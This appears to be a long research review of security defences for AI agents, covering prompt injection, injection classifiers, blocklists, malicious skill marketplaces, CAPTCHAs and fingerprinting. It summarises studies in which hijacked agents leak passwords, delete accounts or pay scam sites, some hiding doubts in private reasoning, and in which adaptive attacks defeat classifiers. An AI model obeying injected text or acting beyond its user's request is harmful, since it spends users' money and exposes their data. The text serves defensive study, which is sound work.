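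Agents that use real accounts cause a larger problem. When an agent works in its user's Gmail account, Google's own servers send the mail, and it passes authentication as gmail.com. No provider can block gmail.com over one abusive user, so Google has to find the account. A spammer with 500 accounts that each send 20 messages a day could send 10,000 messages a day while keeping each account far below the bulk threshold.

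A provider can learn little from complaint rates about senders this small. One complaint about 20 messages is a rate of 5%, but it could easily reflect nothing more than one annoyed recipient. And if 3% of an account's messages drew complaints, ten times Google's ceiling, an account sending 20 messages a day would still have no complaints on 54% of days (0.97^20 = 0.54). Providers can pool the evidence if they can tell which accounts have the same owner, but that is the Sybil problem again. Google's Postmaster Tools dashboards may also omit data on days when a domain sends little mail, although Google says this is to protect users' privacy.

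Complaints also depend on people reading their mail. If agents sort and summarise it instead, fewer people will see the messages they would have reported. Operators could let agents file reports, but an attacker could then try to manipulate the agents into reporting a competitor.

A hijacked agent can do still more damage as a sender because its user's contacts trust the address. Antipov (2026), in *Доверили ИИ-агенту ежедневную рутину?*, describes an attack on OpenAI's Atlas and other AI browsers in which a hidden command in Hebrew got past their defences. The dangers included purchases with the user's money and spam to the user's contacts. Such spam would correctly pass SPF, DKIM and DMARC because it does come from the user's account.

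### When an agent reads the message

On 22 October 2026, Sublime Security observed invoice fraud aimed at both people and AI agents. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes messages that impersonated a cybersecurity company and asked financial controllers to pay about $88,000. The messages also contained instructions for any agent that read them, written in invisible text and invisible characters.

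The closest successor to the content filter is a prompt-injection classifier, which an operator can put in front of the agent to look for such instructions. Many are small language models trained on ordinary text and known injections. The classifier gives each new text a risk score, and the operator blocks text that scores above a threshold.

A prompt injection is harder to define than spam. "Send the invoice to this address" is an ordinary request in a message from the user's colleague but an attack in a product review. A classifier needs to know what the user wants and who wrote the text, and it may not be able to tell either from the text alone. It would also miss a fake shop that contains no injected instructions.

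### What a comment on a web page can do

For *Mind the Web*, Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues (2025) built a travel site called City-Explorer and posted malicious comments and images on it. They then gave harmless tasks, such as summarising a page, to four browsing agents: OpenAI's Operator, Browser Use, OpenOperator and Do Browser, an extension that works inside the user's own browser.

All four agents did things their users had not asked for. Do Browser joined a video call with the camera and microphone on, and sent a saved Facebook password to the attackers' server. Browser Use uploaded a file from the user's computer, and OpenOperator reloaded a page until it crashed. Operator posted an embarrassing comment, but it normally asked for confirmation first, so getting it to do this was much harder unless the user had told it to handle the whole task alone.

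The paper's best-known figure, a success rate of 80% to 100%, comes from Browser Use alone. Shapira and colleagues tested it with several models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and ran 20 trials of each attack on each model. They sometimes adjusted the wording of the more complex attacks. For an 80% rate, or 16 successes in 20 trials, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to 94%. The experiment convincingly shows that these agents were easy to hijack, but it doesn't establish an 80% rate for all four agents.

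### MUZZLE

People wrote the attacks in *Mind the Web*. *MUZZLE* (Syros, Kerschbaumer and colleagues, 2026) automates this work with a system that attacks agents on a closed network of realistic websites. The system first records which parts of each page an agent reads during a normal task. It ranks the places where an ordinary user could post text, then drafts an injection and revises it based on the model's responses. It then runs the whole task and checks whether the agent completed the harmful action. If not, it changes the text or tries another place.

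The researchers used a code repository, a forum, a classifieds site and a database tool. In their main experiment, they ran Browser Use with GPT-4o five times for each of 11 combinations of task and attack goal. The agent at least adopted the attacker's goal in 43 of the 55 runs, and fully achieved it in 18. Tests with other models and another agent brought the total to 44 complete attacks. In one of these attacks, an agent that was supposed to manage issues in the code repository logged in to the forum with stored credentials and deleted its user's account there.

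When Syros and colleagues reran a selection of successful attacks, 86.7% worked, compared with 20% for a fixed template from earlier research. They included only goals that MUZZLE had already achieved, so 86.7% measures how reliably a successful attack works again and is of little use for estimating the chance of finding one. The models were also fairly old by 2026, and the agents had no dedicated defences against injection.

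The researchers then tested nine classifiers on 817 records of pages with injections and 109 records of clean pages. The table shows results for five of the classifiers. The last column gives the results when the classifiers were given only the injected text.

| Classifier | Injected pages caught | Clean pages wrongly flagged | Injections caught without the page |
|---|---|---|---|
| DataSentinel | 32% | 5.5% | 1% |
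| Prompt Guard | 22% | 1.8% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 14% | 0% | 59% |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | 3% | 2.8% | 1% |
| Protect AI, version 2 | 89% | 98.2% | 56% |

Protect AI's classifier caught most injected pages only because it flagged nearly everything. DataSentinel missed two thirds of the attacks and would still wrongly flag nearly 6% of clean pages. The comparison is a little unfair to Llama Guard, which Meta designed to detect harmful content in general. But MUZZLE generated attacks designed to persuade the agent, not to evade these classifiers, and most still got past them.

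### Attackers who adapt to the defence

A real attacker can test a message against a defence and rewrite it until it passes. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against this kind of attacker in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Some were designed to stop prompt injection, and others to stop jailbreaks, in which the user tries to make a model break its own rules. The researchers produced the attacks using automated search, reinforcement learning and a competition with more than 500 human participants.

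Attack success rates were originally reported as near zero for most of the 12 defences, but they rose above 90% for most of them under adaptive attack. A standard set of attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting, a defence that marks which text the model should trust, while the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. The search also succeeded in over 90% of cases against three classifiers (Protect AI, Prompt Guard and Google's Model Armor) and in 71% against a fourth, PIGuard.

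The test conditions favoured the attacker, because the search received the classifiers' confidence scores, which an outsider usually can't see, and the researchers assumed the attacker had plenty of computing power. But the human participants did at least as well as the search. On a selected set of scenarios, they collectively succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69%.

Later research mostly supports these findings, though with lower figures. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared fixed and adaptive attacks on several defences for a small open model, Qwen3-4B. The strongest fixed attack on each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, compared with 41.8% for the strongest adaptive attack.

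*PIShield* (2025) is the main counterevidence. Its classifier examines a language model's internal activity instead of the words alone, and it missed few injections even when the attacker had full access to the model and the classifier. However, PIShield's developers designed those attacks themselves. Several of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had also done well in their developers' own tests, so an independent attack on PIShield would be more informative.

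### How robust the models have become

Operators also train models to ignore injections, and this seems to have helped considerably. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. The 41 scenarios covered agents that use software tools, write code or operate a computer screen. In 32 of them, an attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final reply to the user gave no sign of it.

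Attacks succeeded against all 13 models, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could see the conversation and knew which action to trigger, so a real attacker would probably do worse. On the other hand, each attack had only one turn to work, and many participants were presumably beginners. A small number of skilled participants accounted for a disproportionate share of the successes.

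A recipient can report a spam message after reading it, but an attack that satisfies the concealment rule leaves the user with a normal reply and nothing to report. The operator may therefore never receive the examples it needs to improve its classifier. Competitions can supply some of these examples. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the organiser, Gray Swan, has repeated this competition several times and added a bug bounty for attacks on agents in commercial use.

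Newer models do better still. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that no attack succeeded against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. On a Gray Swan test that allowed 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, compared with 5.5% against Opus 4.8. If each browser scenario counts as one independent trial, zero successes in 129 is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%.

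Agents in actual use have been less secure than the best test results suggest. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four research teams broke AI agents within ten days in July 2026. Claude for Chrome was among the targets. In August, Zenity Labs presented a group of attacks it calls PleaseFix. *Письмо в ящике, хаос в браузере* (Antipov, 2026) explains that the user only has to ask a browser agent to sort their mail. A hidden instruction in one message can then lead the agent to read private files, send data to the attacker or take over accounts.

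### Why 99% is not enough

A spam filter that stops 99% of spam is a good filter. If 100 spam messages arrive, about one reaches the inbox and the recipient deletes it. Suppose a classifier stops 99% of injections, and any injection that gets through hijacks the agent. If each attack has an independent 1% chance, the probability that at least one of 100 succeeds is

1 − 0.99^100 = 0.63

The filter is equally accurate in both cases, but one successful injection can make an agent spend the user's money or reveal a password. An attacker can also send 100 emails for almost nothing. If the filter misses 0.1% of injections, the chance that at least one gets through is about 10% for 100 attempts and 63% for 1,000.

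Test results suggest that the independence assumption is wrong. VentureBeat reports that a single attempt against Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model was operating a graphical interface without added safeguards. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would reach 95% by the 15th. The measured rate was only 78.6% by the 200th, probably because some scenarios were easy to break and others resisted almost everything. When the chance of success varies like this, the simple formula overstates the risk from repeated attempts. It can also understate the risk, because an attacker may learn from each failure and do better on the next attempt.

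Most users will not face 100 serious attempts, but an attacker can target many users at once. If a million agents read a popular page and 0.1% of them follow an instruction in one comment, the attacker hijacks 1,000 agents.

Anthropic tested its Chrome extension against an automated attacker that combined techniques known to work. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports a 1% success rate for the attacker and calls that a meaningful risk. *Building Browser Agents* (Vardanyan, 2025) argues that even 1% is unacceptable for an agent with access to its user's bank, email and company systems. Vardanyan founded a company that makes a more restricted kind of browser agent, so he has a commercial interest in that conclusion. But the conclusion seems reasonable, since a bank would probably not accept a 1% chance of paying out on each forged cheque.

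### Filters combined with limits

Defenders of filters can reply that a filter only has to make successful attacks rarer, because ordinary code can limit the damage from each one. Suppose a classifier stops 99 of 100 attacks and the remaining one hijacks the agent. If the user has authorized only a single purchase of up to $30, and code outside the model enforces those limits, the user loses at most $30.

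Nasr and colleagues accept part of this argument. They call classifiers a useful but limited component because classifiers are easy to install and stop some unsophisticated attacks. In the Opus 4.6 test, added safeguards reduced the attack success rate after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%. That is a real improvement, but the remaining rate is still far too high for an agent with unrestricted access to a bank account.

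Checks in ordinary code have produced better results. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) used an automated attacker that revised its strategy over hundreds of rounds to extract secrets from models. The attacker made more than 20,000 attacks on nine configurations, and every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defence that held was a check in the application's code, which examined each reply before the user received it and let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. Secrets are an unusually easy case, because code can search a reply for a known password but cannot tell from an order whether the user wanted it.

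A filter can also run in a separate model that cannot act. In *WebMCP-Phalanx*, Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026) built such a system for WebMCP, a draft web standard that lets pages offer agents tools such as search or booking. One model inspects untrusted tool descriptions and results but cannot use tools. Another can use the tools but receives untrusted text only after the first has approved it. An injection that fools the inspecting model can therefore do harm only if it also reaches the model that can use tools.

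In their tests, none of the 80 attacks in tool descriptions succeeded, and two of the 80 in tool results did. The agents completed their normal tasks about as well as before. The two attacks succeeded because a malicious tool's name prompted the agent to use the tool before the inspection had finished. An attacker who knew the system could exploit this deliberately, so the researchers recommend blocking every tool until the inspection is complete. That should prevent this kind of attack, but the inspecting model is still a classifier, and an adaptive attacker can look for other ways to get past it.

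Shapira and colleagues suggest a check that reads no web content. A second model would receive only the user's original task and the agent's proposed action, and would judge whether the action follows from the task. An injected comment could not address this model directly. They did not test the idea. One fairly clear weakness is that if the user asks for a water filter and the agent proposes to buy one, the second model will probably approve, even if a comment steered the agent to the attacker's shop.

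Another approach is to check where text came from. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) argues that defences hold up better against adaptive attackers when they depend on something an attacker cannot easily change, such as the origin of the content. Email already does a version of this with DKIM, and an agent could be stricter with instructions from senders it cannot verify. The web is harder, because a shop's product page comes from the shop's domain even when strangers wrote the reviews on it. The shop would have to mark which text came from strangers, and agents would have to respect the marks.

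Limits work best when the harmful action is unlike the user's task. An agent that only has to summarise a page doesn't need access to the camera or to saved passwords, so removing that access would have prevented the worst results in *Mind the Web*. But Dziemian and colleagues chose harmful actions that resembled the agent's normal work. In one scenario, the user asked for help with urgent email. The attack made the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary, and an agent that sorts mail needs permission to do both.

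## Dangerous-site lists and malware scanning

Filters examine text that has already reached the agent. A browser can act earlier by blocking pages from a list of dangerous sites, and a software marketplace can refuse to distribute harmful programs. Both defences now matter for AI agents, which open pages and run add-ons for their users.

### How a browser checks an address

Google Safe Browsing is the best-known list of dangerous sites, and Chrome, Firefox and Safari all use it. The browser has to check every page the user opens, but sending every address to Google would give the company a record of the user's browsing. Safe Browsing therefore works with hashes, the hard-to-reverse strings that Cloudflare also uses for its Hashed User ID.

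The browser creates several forms of the address, because the list may contain a single page or a whole domain. It then hashes each form and keeps only the first 32 bits, called the prefix.

```
Address:            https://parcels.bad-shop.example/track?id=7
Forms checked:      parcels.bad-shop.example/track?id=7
                    parcels.bad-shop.example/track
                    parcels.bad-shop.example/
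                    bad-shop.example/track?id=7
                    bad-shop.example/track
                    bad-shop.example/
Hash of last form:  5e1f09c4a27b...   (invented for this example)
Prefix:             5e1f09c4
```

In the classic version, the browser compares these prefixes with a list stored on the user's machine. If none matches, the page opens and Google learns nothing. If one matches, the browser sends that prefix to Google, which returns the full hashes of all listed addresses that begin with it. The browser shows a warning only if one of them matches its own full hash. The full check is necessary because a harmless form can match a listed prefix by accident. There are about 4.3 billion possible prefixes, so if the list has a million entries, the chance of this is about 1 in 4,300.

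A stored list goes out of date between updates, and many phishing sites exist only briefly. Since 2024, Chrome has therefore checked prefixes with Google's server while the page loads. It sends them through another company's relay, which hides the user's IP address from Google.

The list still misses many sites. *ScamWorld* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a measurement in which Safe Browsing flagged fewer than one in five phishing sites, with an average delay of 4.5 days.

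### When an agent gets the warning

If an address is on the list, the browser covers the page with a warning. The user can go back with one click or open the details and continue anyway. This leaves the decision to a person, and most people stop. Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt found in *Alice in Warningland* (2013) that users continued past about a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings and about a quarter of Chrome's.

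When an agent drives the browser, the warning may reach the model as a screenshot, as text or as a page that failed to load, depending on the harness. The model may well go back, but it can also click the link to continue. A safer design would have ordinary code in the harness end the visit unless the user agrees to continue.

Some agents may never receive a warning. Anthropic's extension works inside the user's Chrome, so Chrome's own check should cover the pages it opens. In a cloud browser, the operator has to make sure that a check is running. One small test suggests that some set-ups have none. For *MalURLBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected malicious sites from public blocklists and had the agent Browser Use visit three that they had confirmed only showed advertisements. It opened all three normally. Google's list may not have included these sites, so the test doesn't prove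 that Safe Browsing was off, but evidently nothing in that set-up checked the blocklists that did include them.

### Can a model recognise a dangerous address?

Kong and colleagues mainly tested whether a model can judge an address by itself. Whoever controls a domain can put almost any words before and after it, as in "www.google.com.bad-shop.example" or "bad-shop.example/this-is-a-popular-delivery-service". They built 61,845 disguised addresses of this kind and tested 12 models in ten settings, such as parcel tracking and job search. They prompted the models to watch for attacks. They counted an attack as successful if the model accepted the address, whether or not the page would have done any harm.

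Success rates ranged from 32.9% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 99.9% for Mixtral 8x7B. These models are now very old. Where the disguises worked less than about 10% of the time, the researchers used another model to rewrite them. The 32.9% figure includes these rewrites; GPT-3.5 Turbo accepted only 14% of the original addresses, averaged over the ten settings.

A list handles this attack much better than a model does. The disguises change everything except the domain, and Safe Browsing also checks the bare domain, so one entry would catch every disguise. Kong and colleagues instead trained a small model, URLGuard, on 280 labelled addresses. It lowered the attack's success rate by 81 percentage points on average, but that figure does not count the harmless addresses URLGuard might block.

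### ScamWorld

A list of dangerous sites can't protect against a site that nobody has listed yet. Wu and colleagues describe a 2026 case in which the top sponsored result in a Google search for a television on wheels led to a fake online store posing as the supermarket chain ALDI. The store had a throwaway domain, false scarcity counters and trust seals that no organisation had issued. An agent shopping for a user would have seen the same advertisement.

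Scam sites disappear quickly, so the researchers rebuilt 363 of them, including fake shops, investment schemes and rental listings, as working local copies that could not move real money. The sites were in 26 languages. Each of the 377 tasks on these sites was an ordinary request, such as booking a flat, and the agent started on the scam site. The site always showed at least one clear sign of fraud before the final step. The researchers counted an agent as deceived if it took that step, for example by paying, even if it expressed doubts. They built 53 legitimate sites in the same way to check whether agents were refusing everything.

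Six models each attempted every task once. The last column gives the results of a separate experiment, in which the researchers asked the agents directly whether each site was a scam.

| Model | Deceived | Stopped and warned the user | Completed tasks on legitimate sites | Recognised scams when asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 11% | 79% | 94% | 96% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 18% | 79% | 100% | 88% |
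| Qwen3.8 Flash | 18% | 81% | 100% | 100% |
| Kimi K3 | 23% | 76% | 100% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 26% | 72% | 96% | 99% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 35% | 65% | 100% | 98% |

The models differed most on certain frauds. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash went ahead with 58% of the fraudulent investments, compared with 11% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Several of the six are their makers' smaller, cheaper models, so the strongest agents may do better.

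Agents completed 28% of the scams that asked for a payment but only 2% of those that asked for passwords, card details or access to a cryptocurrency wallet. Developers have probably put more effort into training models to protect passwords than training them to question fees.

In 45% of the deceived runs, the agent mentioned a specific risk before going ahead, so failure to notice the fraud explains only some of the losses. One agent noted that a site wanted 200 roubles to release a withdrawal of 100 roubles, and then paid. When agents explained why they had continued despite a concern, they usually cited the user's request. Some treated a spending limit as approval for unexpected charges. For example, an agent reasoning this way would take a $30 limit for a water filter as approval for a $30 "activation fee".

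The concern often appeared only in the model's private reasoning. A user or monitoring system that read only the messages the model wrote as it acted would have missed it.

On three of the models, adding a one-sentence warning to the request cut the average deception rate by 24 percentage points, from about 25% to roughly 1%. The warning said that some sites may be scams and that the agent should check before paying or sharing details. Telling agents that their payments were real and irreversible changed the rate by only one percentage point.

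The same note lowered completion on legitimate sites by three percentage points, which matters because most sites are honest. Suppose 100,000 shopping tasks include 100 that lead to a scam. The note would prevent about 24 deceptions and make about 3,000 legitimate purchases fail, so it would be worth adding only if a deception does more than about 125 times as much harm as a failed purchase. That ratio is plausible when the purchase is a rental deposit but not when it is a water filter, so an operator might reserve the note for large payments or unfamiliar shops.

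These results could be too favourable to the agents. Wu and colleagues had to add the sign of fraud themselves on about half of the scam sites, because either the real site revealed the problem only after payment or the saved copy was incomplete. An agent would have much less to notice on a fake shop's site that looks normal until the goods fail to arrive. The experiment also had no human comparison group, so it can't show whether agents are easier to cheat than people.

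### What a list cannot catch

Even a list with no delay would miss some dangerous sites, because a site can show different pages to different visitors, a practice called cloaking. Fraudsters already use it to show harmless pages to the crawlers that look for phishing. A site could easily identify an agent by its published user-agent string and serve a hostile page only to that agent, while Google's crawler and a suspicious customer would both see an ordinary shop.

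Lists also leave out lawful sites whose terms the user would reject. A subscription that is cheap for a week and expensive afterwards is often legal, and Safe Browsing looks mainly for phishing, malware and unwanted software. Agents proceeded with 12% to 38% of ScamWorld's subscription traps, depending on the model. Those sites were fraudulent, but a lawful shop can use a similar page design. Lists also can't block Reddit or an online store just because a stranger has posted a prompt injection there.

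### Skills are instructions as well as code

Agents also take in hostile material through add-ons. OpenClaw, an open-source agent formerly called Clawdbot and Moltbot, became very popular in early 2026. People run it on their own computers and connect it to their email, files and messaging accounts. They extend it with skills from a public marketplace called ClawHub. A skill is a folder containing a text file that tells the agent how to do a task, such as summarising videos or tracking a cryptocurrency wallet. Some skills also include scripts.

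Malware scanners were designed for programs. They compare a file with known malware and look for suspicious code. App stores add a review before publication, and phones restrict each app to certain permissions. An agent's skill, by contrast, usually runs with all of the agent's access, and much of its content is ordinary English. An instruction to send the user's notes to a certain address may be a backup skill's whole purpose or a way to steal the notes.

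Many harmful skills have combined text and code. The security company Koi (2026) describes a campaign it calls ClawHavoc, in which skills looked professional but had a "Prerequisites" section with instructions for the user or agent to install another program first. That program, which stole passwords and cryptocurrency, was stored on another site, so the skill itself contained little for a malware scanner to recognise.

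A skill can also change after a reviewer has approved it. *Technical Report* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, 2026), a study by the security company Snyk, found that 2.9% of ClawHub skills relied on content from outside addresses that could control the agent's behaviour, as did 21% of confirmed malicious skills. A skill for Moltbook, the social platform for agents, regularly fetched new instructions from Moltbook's site, so whoever ran the site could have redirected every agent that used the skill.

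### Where "12 to 20%" came from

In June, Riley (2026) wrote in *Building Trust Infrastructure for Agentic AI* that researchers had found that 12% to 20% of skills on ClawHub and similar repositories were malicious. The article names no study, but the numbers match two counts of ClawHub from early February.

The lower figure matches Koi's audit of all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub, which found 341 malicious ones, or 12%. The ClawHavoc campaign accounted for 335 of them, mostly near-copies with slightly different names. Counting the campaign as a single skill would lower the share to about 0.3%. The 12% is a fair estimate of the chance that a randomly chosen listing was malicious that week, but it does not measure how many people installed one.

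The higher figure matches Bitdefender's *Technical Advisory*, which reports almost 900 malicious skills, nearly 20% of the total. An automated scan flagged these, and Bitdefender examined only about 400 of them in depth. It traced malicious uploads to 14 accounts, one of which had published 354 skills. Bitdefender's *Helpful Skills or Hidden Payloads?* gives 17% for the first week of February, but SecurityBrief UK notes that the company did not disclose how many skills it had analysed.

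Snyk examined the same marketplace in the same week and got a much lower number. Its researchers confirmed 76 malicious skills by hand among 3,984, or 1.9%. They did not have time to review everything their scanner had flagged, so the true share was probably higher. They also found at least one critical security issue in 13.4% of the skills, but that category includes suspicious downloads that may be harmless. Snyk (2026) announced the study with a headline about 1,467 malicious payloads, but in the report that figure is the number of skills with security issues, which can be as minor as careless handling of a password.

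Studies of larger collections found far lower shares. In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) used pattern matching to select 4,287 suspicious skills from 98,380 in two other registries. They ran these in isolated containers with fake passwords and keys to see whether the skills would steal them. After a manual review, 157 remained, more than half of them made by one actor. This method rarely flags harmless skills, but it misses any malicious skill that the pattern matching didn't select or that did nothing harmful during the test. *MalSkills* (2026) used an automated detector on about 150,000 skills from seven registries, and reviewers confirmed 400 of the 620 it flagged.

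| Count | Where | Skills examined | Malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitdefender | ClawHub, early February | about 5,000 | almost 900 | nearly 20% |
| Koi, first count | ClawHub, early February | 2,857 | 341 | 12% |
| Koi, update | ClawHub, 16 February | over 10,700 | 824 | 8% |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | ClawHub, early February | 3,984 | 76 | 1.9% |
| *MalSkills* | Seven registries | about 150,000 | 400 | 0.3% |
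| Liu and colleagues | Two other registries, January | 98,380 | 157 | 0.16% |

The claim of 12% to 20% is therefore defensible for one marketplace during a flood of automated uploads, but it did not describe skill repositories well by June. Koi's own figure had already fallen to 8% by mid-February because ClawHub was growing faster than the number of malicious skills. *MalSkillBench* (2026) also analysed 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and concluded that they reflect a few large campaigns, most of them familiar software attacks in a new form.

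### What the marketplaces changed

ClawHub began scanning every skill in February 2026 with VirusTotal, a service that combines the results of about 70 antivirus engines. The Hacker News' *Malicious ClawHub Skills* (2026) explains that ClawHub first computes a hash of the skill and looks it up in VirusTotal's database. A hash matches only an exact copy, so ClawHub uploads any skill without a match for analysis by a language model. According to OpenClaw, the marketplace automatically approves skills judged benign, puts a warning on suspicious ones and blocks malicious ones. It rescans them all every day. Trail of Bits' *The sorry state of skill distribution* (2026) reports that another marketplace, skills.sh, added scanners from three security companies. Trail of Bits tested several marketplace scanners and found ways past them.

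The share of malicious skills on ClawHub appears to have fallen since then. In *ClawHub Security Signals*, Koc, Erichsen and colleagues published the marketplace's own verdicts on 67,453 skills as of 31 May. Its automated review judged 206 (0.3%) malicious and 37.8% suspicious. But a language model made nearly all of these judgements, and the researchers warn against using them to measure how common malicious skills are. The drop from 12% also reflects removals and rapid growth as well as scanning, so it can't show how much the scanning achieved.

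The data are more useful for comparing scanners. VirusTotal flagged 73% of the skills with a malicious verdict but only 13% of the suspicious ones. SkillSpector, an NVIDIA tool that examines a skill's instructions and the access it requests, flagged 75% of the suspicious skills. It also flagged a third of the skills that the review considered clean, so a marketplace that blocked everything SkillSpector flagged would lose nearly half its catalogue. Of the skills flagged by at least one of the three scanners, 82% were flagged by only one. Koc and colleagues conclude that no single scanner should decide which skills to block.

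Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, looked for harmful skills that ClawHub had failed to block between February and May. It found five, and OpenClaw deleted them after the report. Three delivered malware, including one that used the same server as the February attacks.

The other two skills did harm through their instructions. The first posed as a financial adviser and told the agent to recommend products through links that earned its publisher a commission. It fetched the list of products from the publisher's site each time, so the publisher could change the advice after ClawHub approved the skill. The second told agents to pool their users' cryptocurrency in the publisher's wallet before the launch of a new token. The publisher could buy the token first at the lowest price and sell later to outsiders who mistook the agents' activity for real demand.

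Scanning on the user's own machine has a similar weakness. VirusTotal (2026) offers an OpenClaw plug-in that scans files as they appear in the agent's folders. By default, it checks instruction files only by their hashes, to avoid uploading private prompts. But changing one word in a harmful instruction file is enough to stop it from matching a known hash.

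## CAPTCHAs and browser fingerprints

Scanners and lists of dangerous sites protect visitors and their agents. Sites, in turn, need to know whether a visitor is a person or a program. A CAPTCHA gives the visitor a task, and if the visitor answers correctly, the site infers that a person is present. A fingerprint combines small details of a visitor's connection, browser and behaviour, which the site uses to infer what kind of software is visiting.

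### What a solved CAPTCHA shows

CAPTCHA stands for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart". *Explaining CAPTCHA* (Rijo, 2026) describes its premise as economic. The task takes a person little effort but takes software a lot of resources, so it hardly bothers one customer but is an obstacle to somebody registering thousands of accounts. Early CAPTCHAs showed distorted letters. Later ones asked visitors to pick out images, drag a slider or fit a missing piece into a picture.

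Solving a CAPTCHA never guaranteed that a visitor was genuine, because abusers could pay workers in "CAPTCHA farms" to solve the puzzles for their bots. But they had to pay for every account, which often made abuse unprofitable.

Many sites now show a puzzle only to suspicious visitors, or to no one. Google's reCAPTCHA analyses cursor movements, cookies and browsing behaviour, and Cloudflare's Turnstile examines the browser in the background. Another tool, Anubis, makes the browser do a calculation that takes little computing power for one visit but a lot for millions. It doesn't test whether the visitor is a person, and an agent with a full browser can do the calculation.

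### How well AI solves CAPTCHAs in 2026

In 2025, the strongest agents solved only about 40% of the puzzles in the Open CaptchaWorld benchmark, according to *CaptchaMind* (2026). In *HLL*, Song, Su and colleagues (2026) later tested eight models on ten types of puzzle, and the best solved 90%. The table shows results for the top three. The last column counts a correct answer only if the recorded clicks and drags were consistent with a valid way of solving the puzzle.

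| Model | Standard puzzles | On a cluttered page | Harder versions | Actions also checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% | 79% | 62% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% | 66% | 24% | 45% |
| GPT-5.4 | 70% | 70% | 37% | 26% |

All three models transcribed distorted text perfectly, so the oldest kind of CAPTCHA does not stop them. The steep drop in the last column suggests that a site can learn more from how a visitor solves a puzzle than from the answer. However, the researchers wrote these checks themselves, and commercial ones may be easier or harder to pass.

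An abuser doesn't need one of the leading models to solve CAPTCHAs. In *CaptchaArena*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model on 20 types of puzzle and raised its success rate from 11.4% to 71.7%. Three general-purpose commercial models scored between 49% and 69% on the same puzzles, and two people averaged 94.1%. Before training, the small model submitted an answer to only about a fifth of the puzzles, so much of its early failure had little to do with vision.

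As with prompt injection, repeated attempts help an abuser less than they would if each attempt were independent. After the first stage of training, the small model solved 70.5% of puzzles on a single attempt but only 86% within five, because it kept failing the same puzzles. A visitor can usually ask for a different puzzle, though, which should bring the success rate closer to the 99% or more expected from independent attempts.

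The strongest models available by late 2026 are newer than any in these tests and probably do better, though not reliably. *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?* (Schneier, 2026) discusses an episode from an Anthropic security report in which one of the company's most powerful models had to find the shape that didn't match the others. The model went over the same images so many times that the puzzle expired.

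A site could make its puzzles harder, but people already fail about one in 17 of the puzzles in CaptchaArena. As models approach the human success rate, any puzzle that stops most agents will also stop many customers.

### What goes into a fingerprint

Fingerprinting doesn't require the visitor to complete a task. Before a page loads, the site receives the visitor's IP address, which identifies the company that runs the visitor's network, and the opening message of TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic. This message lists the encryption methods that the visitor's software supports, and the contents and order of the list vary with the software. A tool called JA4 condenses the list into a short string, which sites can compare with the strings of known browsers and bots.

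The browser then sends headers with each request that include its name and preferred language. Once the page has loaded, a script can read the screen size, installed fonts and number of processor cores, and record typing, scrolling and mouse movements.

These details can help identify an agent even if none of them is secret or unique. Two research teams independently found that ChatGPT Agent reported a screen of 1280 by 960 pixels and 13 processor cores. Many computers have one of these traits, but very few people use a computer with both.

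### Three studies of agent fingerprints

Three studies tested whether such details can distinguish agents from people and from each other. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix et al., 2026) tested Claude for Chrome, ChatGPT Agent, Browser Use, Skyvern, OpenClaw and Crawl4AI on its own test sites. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) tested the first four of these, along with OpenAI's Atlas, Perplexity's Comet and Meta's Manus. *Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong et al., 2026) tested agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, as well as Browser Use, Skyvern, AutoGen and three conventional crawlers.

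Each team trained a classifier to identify the agent, or recognise a person, from the record of a visit. The table gives accuracy for Fayolle's and Kang's teams and F1 scores for Wang's team.

| | Fayolle and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | Kang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the comparison | The researchers, on two laptops | 56 students, on their own computers | 30 people, on the researchers' laptop |
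| IP address and network | 60% | – | – |
| TLS | 45% | – | 77% |
| HTTP headers | – | – | 82% |
| Timing of requests | – | – | 86% |
| Browser traits | 93% | 0.82 | – |
| Typing, scrolling and mouse | – | 0.999 | 100% |
| All signals combined | 99.3% | 1.00 | 100% |

Network signals alone are a weak way to identify agents, according to all the studies. In tests by Kang and colleagues, Google's, OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents sent nearly identical network traffic, and the classifier never correctly identified Google's from TLS or headers alone.

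Two studies disagree somewhat about whether browser traits can identify agents. Fayolle and colleagues could identify most agents this way, while Wang and colleagues found that Atlas, Browser Use and Claude for Chrome had identical browser fingerprints on the same Mac. Browser traits mostly describe the machine, so the results depend heavily on how many machines and agents a study uses.

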